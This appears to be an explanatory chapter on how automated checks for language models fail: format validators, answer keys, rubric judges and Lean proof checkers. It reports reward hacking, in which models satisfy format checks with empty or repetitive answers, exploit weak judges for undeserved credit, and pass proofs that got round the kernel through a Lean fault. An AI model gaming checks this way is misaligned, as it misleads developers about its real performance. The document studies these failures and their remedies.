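If a proxy's errors are small and bounded, selecting on it gives a result close to the best available, however strong the selection. Suppose an examiner's marks out of 100 are always within 3 points of an essay's true quality, and the examiner picks the essay with the highest mark. The best essay's mark is at most 3 points too low, and the chosen essay's mark is at most 3 points too high. The chosen essay is therefore at most 6 points worse than the best one, whether the examiner picks from ten essays or a million.

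This guarantee is uninformative for most pass-or-fail checks. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a single false acceptance is already the largest possible error. The important comparison is then between the false-acceptance rate and the share of outputs that are correct.

Unbounded errors can be harmless too, if large ones are rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how quickly large gaps between the measure and the goal become rare (the tail of the distribution). When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a higher score remains good evidence of higher quality. When large errors are more common, the highest scores mostly come from errors.

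For example, a grading program may give honest work up to 10 points but have a bug that awards 1,000 points to one output in a thousand. If the highest-scoring of ten outputs is selected, the bug has about a 1 per cent chance of deciding the winner. With 10,000 outputs, it is almost certain to. If the outputs that trigger the bug are of average quality, selecting the top scorer is then no better than picking at random, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If they are worse than average, it is worse than picking at random, which is the strong form.

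A proxy must also respond to everything the person values, in the right proportions, because measuring one quality accurately doesn't protect the others. The complete sorting check, for instance, covers the order and contents of the list but not speed, so optimising against it can still produce a very slow function.

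## Checks on text: format validators, answer keys and rubrics

Three kinds of automated check could apply to the clinic's letter, which tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. A format validator would count its words and look for required phrases. An answer key would compare one stated fact, such as the date of the last dose, with a stored value. A rubric lists what a good letter should contain, and a language model would decide whether this letter contains it. Only the rubric comes close to checking whether the letter is relevant and true, and it relies on another model's judgement.

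### Instructions that a program can check

A format validator takes the characters of a response, along with any number or keyword named in the instruction, and returns pass or fail. It ignores the rest of the request. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. The validator checks only for repeated words, so a response without any would pass even if it contained no recipe.

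Developers use sets of such instructions to compare models. The best-known set, IFEval, has 25 templates, each with a short Python function that checks it. By 2025 many models, including some very small ones, scored over 80 per cent on it. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether the skill carried over to unfamiliar instructions. It attaches 58 new constraints to 300 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A constraint may require exactly five numbers, every third word in French, or two statements for each question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, scored below 50 per cent.

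The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's templates. In a smaller experiment that supports this conclusion, they trained a model on one range of limits, such as 20 to 40 sentences, and tested it on another, such as 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on the tested range.

Even these simple programs reject some good work. If a user asks for lower case only, a response that opens with "Sure, here it is:" fails because of the capital "S", even if the rest is in lower case. IFBench therefore also reports a "loose" score, for which the program removes the first or last line and some formatting before checking the response.

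Pyatkin and colleagues then used format checks as the reward in RLVR, training on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges answers to ordinary requests.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RLVR on format checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
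| After RLVR on format checks and a learned reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on format checks alone made the model much better at following constraints and much worse at ordinary conversation. In an extreme case, a model received a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. It also had to write at least 972 words, highlight six passages and include the words "interview", "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". It repeated those five words in bold, over and over.

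The last row of the table shows an attempted remedy. If a response passed a format check, a general reward model scored how well it answered the prompt. A high score added 1 point, and a low score subtracted half a point. This restored most of the conversational quality but kept only about a quarter of the improvement on IFBench.

### Constraint satisfaction and response quality

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. Constraint satisfaction is the share of responses that pass IFBench's programs. For response quality, language models scored from 1 to 10 how well each response answers the request with its constraint removed.

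Even frontier models can satisfy a constraint while giving a poor answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro earned 9.33 for quality on one request given alone. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but earned 2.00 for quality. Among the frontier models in the comparison, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, still measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

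Yoon and colleagues compared three models from the open OLMo 3 family before and after RLVR. All three satisfied more constraints afterwards but gave worse answers. This doesn't prove that format checks caused the decline, because OLMo 3's developers also trained the models on other tasks at that stage.

The researchers got better evidence by training small models in five configurations, rewarding them only for passing format checks. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 per cent, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

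Some of that loss may come from following the user's instructions. A recipe that never repeats a word will be a worse recipe, and the quality mark is not adjusted for the restriction. But quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraint before training. In one such case, a user asked for some code to be explained without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a clear explanation in three sentences and passed. After training, it answered only "config", which also passed.

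Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraint and *y* the response, then

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response satisfies the constraint, and the format check is a proxy for it. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone. The check does not measure this second factor, so a model can score well with a response that nobody would expect to the request.

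Their correction, CALIF, estimates the second factor with the original model's probabilities, averaged over the words of the response. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The researchers compute how probable each answer is given the request alone, and these two values usually form the lower and upper ends of a range. During training, a response below the range earns only the normal reward for passing the check, one inside it also earns a small bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint, and one above it earns nothing.

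The upper limit exists because highly predictable text is often repetitive. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, under different rewards.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Format checks only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Format checks plus a bonus that grows with probability | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
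| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

When the bonus simply grew with probability, the model wrote long, repetitive responses, and quality fell further than it had with format checks alone. The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, but one large enough to restore quality to 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at only 23 per cent.

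Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 per cent and kept quality at 4.59. The gain was less than half of what format checks alone produced, but it came without their loss of quality. On three other tests of instruction following, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, against 14 for format checks alone. CALIF rewards responses that resemble the original model's, which discourages empty answers but can't correct falsehoods that the original model was already likely to produce.

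### Answer keys

An answer-key check compares a response's final answer with a reference and returns a match or no match, ignoring the rest of the response. The program must first find the final answer in the text and then decide which differences in notation matter, and it can go wrong at either step. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5 per cent were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation caused most of these wrong rejections.

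Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested such programs without human marking. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four widely used configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewritten answers in the forms they nominally support. Two of the four were settings of the same library, math-verify, and they gave different results on about half of the answers. The same model can therefore get quite different marks depending on a setting that published results seldom mention.

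With math-verify's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the rejections, and difficult mathematics caused few. The program would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. These are verifier errors, since the criterion was mathematical equality and the program misjudged it. Most should be easy to fix.

One configuration also accepted wrong answers, because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. In Xin's tests, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more. This is better described as a specification error, because the program applied its rule correctly. The rule would suit a physical measurement, but not a question that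 needs an exact count, such as how many ways a committee can be chosen.

Xin's percentages don't show how many correct answers a benchmark fails to count in practice, because real models add stray full stops or unusual spacing less often than the rewriting rules did.

A stricter checker may avoid some mistakes but parse fewer kinds of answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compared math-verify with a stricter program on 40 responses that deserved to pass and 60 that did not. Both programs accepted all 40. Math-verify also accepted 10 of the other 60, which mentioned the right value but never gave it as a proper final answer. The stricter program accepted none of the 60, but it could not parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify. This caused no errors here because all 24 deserved to fail, but in another set the program might have rejected correct answers in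 unfamiliar notation.

Even a perfect comparison with an answer key checks only a model's final answer, not how the model reached it. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the right answer is 1/3. The first solution gets full marks under an answer key, and full reward in RLVR that uses the key. More varied problems reduce the reward such a method earns, but they expose it only if it gives a wrong answer to some of them.

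### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

An answer key also treats "I don't know" like any other wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. A model that doesn't know somebody's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point if it names a random date, and no chance if it admits that it doesn't know.

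Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

Under ordinary marking, *k* is 0, so the expected score is *p*, and guessing beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty, answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If the penalty is 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

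Penalising wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the guesser leads by 64 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser scores 64 − 108, or −44, and the model that abstained still scores 60.

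Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark instructions state how confident a model should be before answering, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. Somebody must still decide how harmful a wrong answer is, and the right penalty for a pub quiz would be far too small for a question about drug doses. The model also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. The argument establishes that ordinary marking never favours abstaining, but not how much of the confident error in today's models comes from marking.

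### Word overlap

An answer key works best when the answer is short. For summaries, researchers long relied on word overlap with a human-written reference. ROUGE, a family of such metrics from 2004, scores a summary by the words or word sequences it shares with the reference, without measuring what the sentences mean.

Suppose the reference is "the drug was stopped before the operation". The sentence "the drug was not stopped before the operation" contains all seven of its words but means the opposite. "Doctors halted the medication ahead of surgery" is accurate but shares only one word with the reference.

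Overlap was still useful for comparing systems that nobody had trained to maximise it. In 2017, Paulus, Xiong and Socher used it as a reward for training a summariser. The version trained on the ROUGE reward alone scored higher on overlap than the conventionally trained version, but people found its summaries much less readable. Combining the two kinds of training produced more readable summaries.

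### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric divides quality into written criteria. A language model acting as judge reads the request, the response and the criteria, and returns a yes or no for each one. If criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>* and the verdict *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the usual score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

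Rubrics are meant to measure relevance by using different criteria for each question, and truth by including the expected facts in those criteria. A rubric for the clinic's letter might require it to name the day of the last dose and explain why the patient should stop. Anything the criteria don't cover, such as a false statement about another drug, doesn't affect the score.

Judges can apply such criteria to meaning and not just to characters, but they make mistakes. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 judges with human labels on whether responses had followed each part of an instruction. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for identifying satisfied constraints and 0.68 for identifying violations. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 0.80 and 0.15. Violations are harder to identify partly because they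 are rarer, and people also scored lower on them (0.74, against 0.92 for satisfied constraints). Judges that overlook violations give credit to responses that don't deserve it, and some judges even accept text with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark.

Exact checks can help even when they cover only part of a task. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging agents that carried out tasks on a simulated phone. When a model judge worked alone, only 53 per cent of the runs it accepted were correct, according to human labels on 450 runs. The second method used exact checks for details such as a contact's identity and for the order and timing of actions, and left free text to the judge. Of the runs it accepted, 99 per cent were correct. This method requires people to write down the correct actions for every task, which is easier for sending an email than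 for explaining a diagnosis.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what happens when a model trains against a judge's verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Within each field, all runs used the same questions, rubrics and training settings.

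For comparison, they used a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both fields. The judges and the panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any disagreement had to come from how they applied the criteria.

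With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after the panel's score had levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured the share on which all three panel members rejected the response. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in the medical run, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. In science it rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

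They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge run peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The strong-judge run kept improving until about step 350 and then roughly held its level. Both ended well above where they began, so even the weak judge's reward produced a net improvement on this measure.

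The judges made three kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something that the criterion required it to state, and when it covered the right topic but not the specific point. For example, a judge might accept a letter that tells the patient when to stop the drug but doesn't explain why, although the criterion asks for both. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same.

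The training reward alone would not have shown a developer when to stop the weak-judge runs. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without it. This gap narrowed as the model learned to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

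The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of medical answers marked by experts, its members and the strong judge each matched the experts' marks with an accuracy score of about 80 out of 100, while the weak judge scored 76. A judge can therefore score only slightly lower on a fixed set of answers and still be much easier to exploit during training.

### A rubric applied correctly

A better judge reduces verifier error, but it can't correct a specification error in the rubric. To look for one, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's responses with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without the rubrics.

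On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their average length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

A likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 9 per cent went to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

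Comparing the runs shows roughly how much each kind of error mattered. Measured without the rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one, so having a better judge apply the same criteria removed more than half of the loss. In science the fall shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. The remaining loss is an upper estimate of the harm from the rubrics, because the strong judge still made some mistakes.

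The size of that loss also depends on what the rubric-free judges valued. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness, and required a long answer with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate one. A patient who wanted every relevant fact might prefer the longer answer. No humans compared the finished responses, and the researchers ran each training condition only once.

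On HealthBench questions, the rubric-free judges scored the trained model below the original by a smaller margin, 0.24 points. HealthBench's own rubrics, which the model had not trained on, give more weight (22.5 per cent) to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more such criteria to the training rubrics, which would test whether missing penalties caused the decline.

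## Type checkers and proof checkers

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Unlike grading with a rubric, this doesn't depend on a judge that can misread an answer. Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants. Many AI developers now train and test models with one called Lean, whose users maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. Lean's verdict on a proof is about as reliable as an automated check can be, but it applies to a formal statement, and somebody still has to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

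### Proofs as programs

Lean checks proofs the way an ordinary type checker checks programs, but with much more expressive types. Each mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that that number has the property.

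Here is a complete Lean proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second. Here the pair is named `h`, and the proof returns its two halves in the opposite order. If the author wrote `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the result would have the type "P and Q" rather than "Q and P", and Lean would reject it as a type error.

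People seldom write long proofs this way. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps and assemble the proof. A tactic may contain bugs, so Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small program that checks every step against the rules of the logic. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on. Most proofs need at most three standard axioms, and an extra one appears in the list if the author marked a gap with the placeholder `sorry`.

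If the kernel works correctly, nobody has to trust the proof's author, who may be a careless student or a model that has learned to cheat.

### From a problem to a score

The kernel's check is one of five steps in a benchmark. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes where errors can enter.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informal problem | Somebody poses a problem in ordinary language | The problem is ambiguous or false |
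| Formal statement | A person or a model translates it into Lean | The translation drops a condition or changes the meaning |
| Proof | A model tries to prove the formal statement | The proof is wrong, which the kernel will detect |
| Kernel verdict | Lean accepts or rejects the proof | The submission avoids the kernel or assumes an extra axiom |
| Reported score | Researchers count the accepted proofs | They use a faulty or unnamed version of the benchmark |

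One problem in the benchmark ProverBench was wrong before anybody translated it. It takes the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*, sets *u* = *y* − 2*x*, and gives the whole-number solutions as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)<sup>*n*</sup>, which swaps *x* and *u*. For *n* = 1 the formula gives *x* = 2 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 5, but the left side is 28 and the right side is 40. With *x* and *u* exchanged, *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, and both sides equal 16.

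Submissions have also bypassed the kernel's checks. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a fault allowed the `apply?` tactic to report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this fault. Lean's developers have since fixed it and released a stricter checker, Comparator. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Comparator compiles the submission in isolation, requires the statement and all the definitions it depends on to match a trusted copy, permits only the three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A model then has to prove the statement it was given, but Comparator cannot check whether that statement is the right one.

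### Subtraction that stops at zero

In Lean, a function must return a value of its declared type for every input. Subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another has to give a natural number, and none is negative, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. By a similar convention, 2/0 is 0.

A translator who overlooks this can make a true statement false. In ordinary arithmetic, *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all numbers. But if the translator declares *a* and *b* as natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 + 3 as 0 + 3, which is 3 instead of 2. The formal statement is false, so every model will fail the problem, however good it is at mathematics.

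The same convention can make a false statement true. The statement "*a* − *b* is never negative" is false for integers but easy to prove for Lean's natural numbers. The translator can avoid both mistakes by declaring the variables as integers, or by adding the condition that *b* is no larger than *a*.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

A formal statement can also have hypotheses that nothing satisfies. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, concerned the smallest period of a sequence. A sequence has period *N* if shifting it by *N* places leaves it unchanged. The translation expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below *N* be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 is always a period below any positive *N*, and no sequence could satisfy the hypotheses.

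This makes the theorem trivial to prove. The hypothesis implies that 0 is not a period, a one-line argument shows that it is, and any conclusion, even 1 = 2, follows from that contradiction. Seen as a program, the proof is a function that nobody can call, because nobody can supply the input it requires, so it never has to return a result of the declared type. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but a model that submits it has solved none of the intended problem. Restricting the condition to numbers between 0 and *N* would fix the statement.

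### The benchmark audit

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards and ran them on 13 released versions of these benchmarks, which contain 10,318 entries in total. The programs reported 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, they also produced mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its hypotheses.

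These figures are not error rates. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F, so one faulty problem may count several times. Most findings are also only warnings. Of these, 1,518 concern a division where the program could not confirm that the divisor is never zero, but the confirmation may be somewhere the program didn't look. When the researchers had a language model review the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed about a third of them and kept every confirmed fault. Half of the 398 certified defects come from ProverBench's practice of declaring statements as axioms, which would allow a model to "prove" a statement by citing it.

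The audit groups faults by the remedy they need. Fidelity faults, such as a missing condition or the wrong kind of number, need a better translation. Evaluation loopholes need a stricter checking program. Maintenance faults need someone to keep the benchmark up to date, because Lean and Mathlib change quickly and an old statement may stop compiling or change its meaning. Researchers have repaired miniF2F in several incompatible ways and often don't report which version they used.

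Experts also find fidelity hard to judge. In the audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise as an example of a missing condition, because its Lean version does not require the vector space to be finite-dimensional. They call this requirement essential, but the theorem is true without it, because the proof needs only that every subspace has a complement. That follows from the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms.

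Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Researchers corrected by hand 20 problems with certified defects that had made them unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively, so the defects had been lowering their scores. Scores fell when the researchers tested models on ProofNet#, a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired statements that were too weak. One benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects may partly cancel, so a plausible score does not show that the statements are sound.

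### Why translation is the weak link

Anyone can find out whether Lean accepts a proof by running Lean on it. No program can settle in the same way whether a formal statement is faithful to its source, because the source is in ordinary language and the intention behind it may not be written down. A program would need an exact formal version of that intention to compare the statement against, and if one existed, there would be no need to translate the source.

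Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, concludes that people should use model judges only to decide whether the formal theorem is the one intended, not to grade proofs. This division is sensible, but Miranda's claim that checking the proof in Lean takes no extra work overlooks the effort of writing it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may find a correct argument and then fail to formalise it, often because the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. Some problems can't be stated in Lean until someone defines the objects they mention.

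Autoformalisation, the translation of mathematics into a formal language by a model, makes the problem of fidelity more pressing because it produces statements faster than experts can read them. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combined three ways of catching bad translations:

- **Semantic check.** One model compares the Lean statement with its source. Separately, a second model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the source or the comments in the code, and another model compares the result with the original.
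- **Numerical check.** A program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points and looks for a mismatch.
- **Vacuity check.** A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other. The program also flags statements that trivial proof methods can settle.

They tested the combination on three sets of translations that people had labelled correct or incorrect, and compared it with a single model, GPT-5.5, acting as judge.

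| Set of statements | Wrong among accepted, combined checks | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct but rejected, combined checks | Correct but rejected, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks let fewer wrong statements through but rejected many more that were labelled correct. Some of those rejections were justified because the labels were wrong. Among the graduate problems, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and experts found a defect in every one. The special-function set is the least independent test because Mei and Douglas built it from the project for which they developed the checks.

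In one case, only the vacuity check found the fault. A reference work lists the zeros of a certain function in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased. No list of all the zeros can satisfy that assumption, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no zero with the smallest real part to put first. The back-translation seemed faithful, every model judge approved it, and the proof compiled.

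In another case, the translation accurately reproduced an error in the source. In the problem, a certain error was supposed to be at most a constant *C* times |*z*|<sup>*m*+1</sup>, for every *m* and every *z* in the unit disc. For the function *e<sup>z</sup>* and *m* = 1, the error is |*z*|, so the bound requires |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², or *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|. No constant *C* can satisfy this for every *z*, because 1/|*z*| grows without limit as *z* approaches 0. The numerical check found this counterexample after all the model judges had accepted the statement.

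Each check has gaps. The numerical check can't evaluate limits or infinite sums, and it may miss a translation that covers too few cases. The placeholder test needs a finished proof, and it exposes contradictory hypotheses only if the proof uses the contradiction. Model judges can also raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for specific types of error, it found 91 per cent of the errors people had labelled, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct.

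### When another check makes results worse

A stronger check can't increase false acceptances among a fixed set of outputs, but it can when rejected outputs go back to the model for revision. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) analyse this situation for autoformalisation in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*. They count a translation as correct if the prover accepts it and it preserves the meaning of the source. Since no program can decide the second condition, they use several imperfect checks as proxies, and the model revises its translation until all of them pass or its budget runs out.

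Let *c* be the share of problems for which this process returns a correct translation, and *w* the share for which it returns a wrong one that passes. Suppose a developer adds a check that rejects a fraction *f* of those correct translations and misses a fraction *m* of the wrong ones. If the model's sequence of attempts stays the same, the new share of wrong translations *w*′ satisfies

$$m\,w \;\le\; w' \;\le\; w + c f$$

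In an example with 100 problems, 70 end with a correct translation, 10 with a wrong one and 20 with none. The new check rejects 10 per cent of the correct translations and misses 40 per cent of the wrong ones. At best, only the 4 wrong translations it misses remain. At worst, later wrong attempts replace the 6 wrong translations it catches and the 7 correct ones it rejects, which makes 17 wrong translations with the 4 it misses. A check that never rejects correct work can't increase the number of wrong results.

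Xu and colleagues also prove that revision can spoil a correct first draft only if some check wrongly rejects it. The damage then lasts if no check covers the change in meaning, if the relevant check fails to detect it, or if the process ranks progress with the prover above a judge's warning. In their experiments, a rule that put the prover first kept changes in meaning that the judges had flagged.

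In their results, Lean accepted 95.9 per cent of the translations of miniF2F problems produced with Reflexion, an existing method that revises drafts using the prover's feedback, but only 75.0 per cent were both accepted and rated faithful. The ratings are a weak substitute for expert review because they came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also wrote the translations in the researchers' own process.

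### AI proofs of open problems

Proof checking is most valuable when nobody knows the answer in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures from Bloom's online collection of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and asked five models to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two within the standard budget and three more in further attempts with larger budgets. One of the five was a conjecture from 1931, which the model disproved. Bloom had checked the statements that a model had translated into Lean, and Comparator checked the proofs, so mathematicians could be confident that the arguments were correct before they had fully understood them.

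A formal proof also reduces how much a person has to read. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised two research papers on Erdős problems, with the target theorems in a separate file. The system proved 258 lemmas and theorems, but a reader who wants to know what the papers established can concentrate on the seven target statements and the definitions they use.

Erdős problem 124 shows what can happen when the statement proved is weaker than the intended one. The problem asks which whole numbers are sums of certain powers. In November 2025, Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, proved it in Lean. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, raised the result on a forum for Lean users, where Bloom pointed out that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which Erdős included in two problem collections in 1997. It did not appear to have settled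 the harder one, which came from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three colleagues. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, though nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation, but Bloom considers the Lean statement a correct version of a question that Erdős did ask. If Bloom is right, the meaning changed before anybody used Lean, and comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text would not have revealed the change. Erdős may have miswritten his own problem, though Bloom stresses that this is speculation.

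Several other results were partial. Adamczewski and Bloom examined nine formal statements, belonging to seven Erdős problems, that another team's agent had resolved. Four of the problems were clearly solved. For a fifth, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The remaining two are still open, because the agent had settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other. All nine proofs were valid, but it would have been wrong to report nine solved problems.

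The kernel also cannot check whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, one of which, problem 397, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

### A long proof and its definitions

Seven target statements are easy to read, but statements in other fields may depend on hundreds of new definitions. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (2026), Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues prove part of a conjecture in geometry and support the proof with about 240,000 lines of Lean. Because Mathlib lacks much of the geometry they needed, they wrote around 500 definitions and took up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses, without proving them in Lean.

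They regard vacuity as the most important failure that can remain after a proof compiles. Their definitions might describe objects that don't exist, or one of the borrowed results might be false as written in Lean. Constructing an example of the geometric objects in Lean would rule out the first possibility, but they haven't done this yet.

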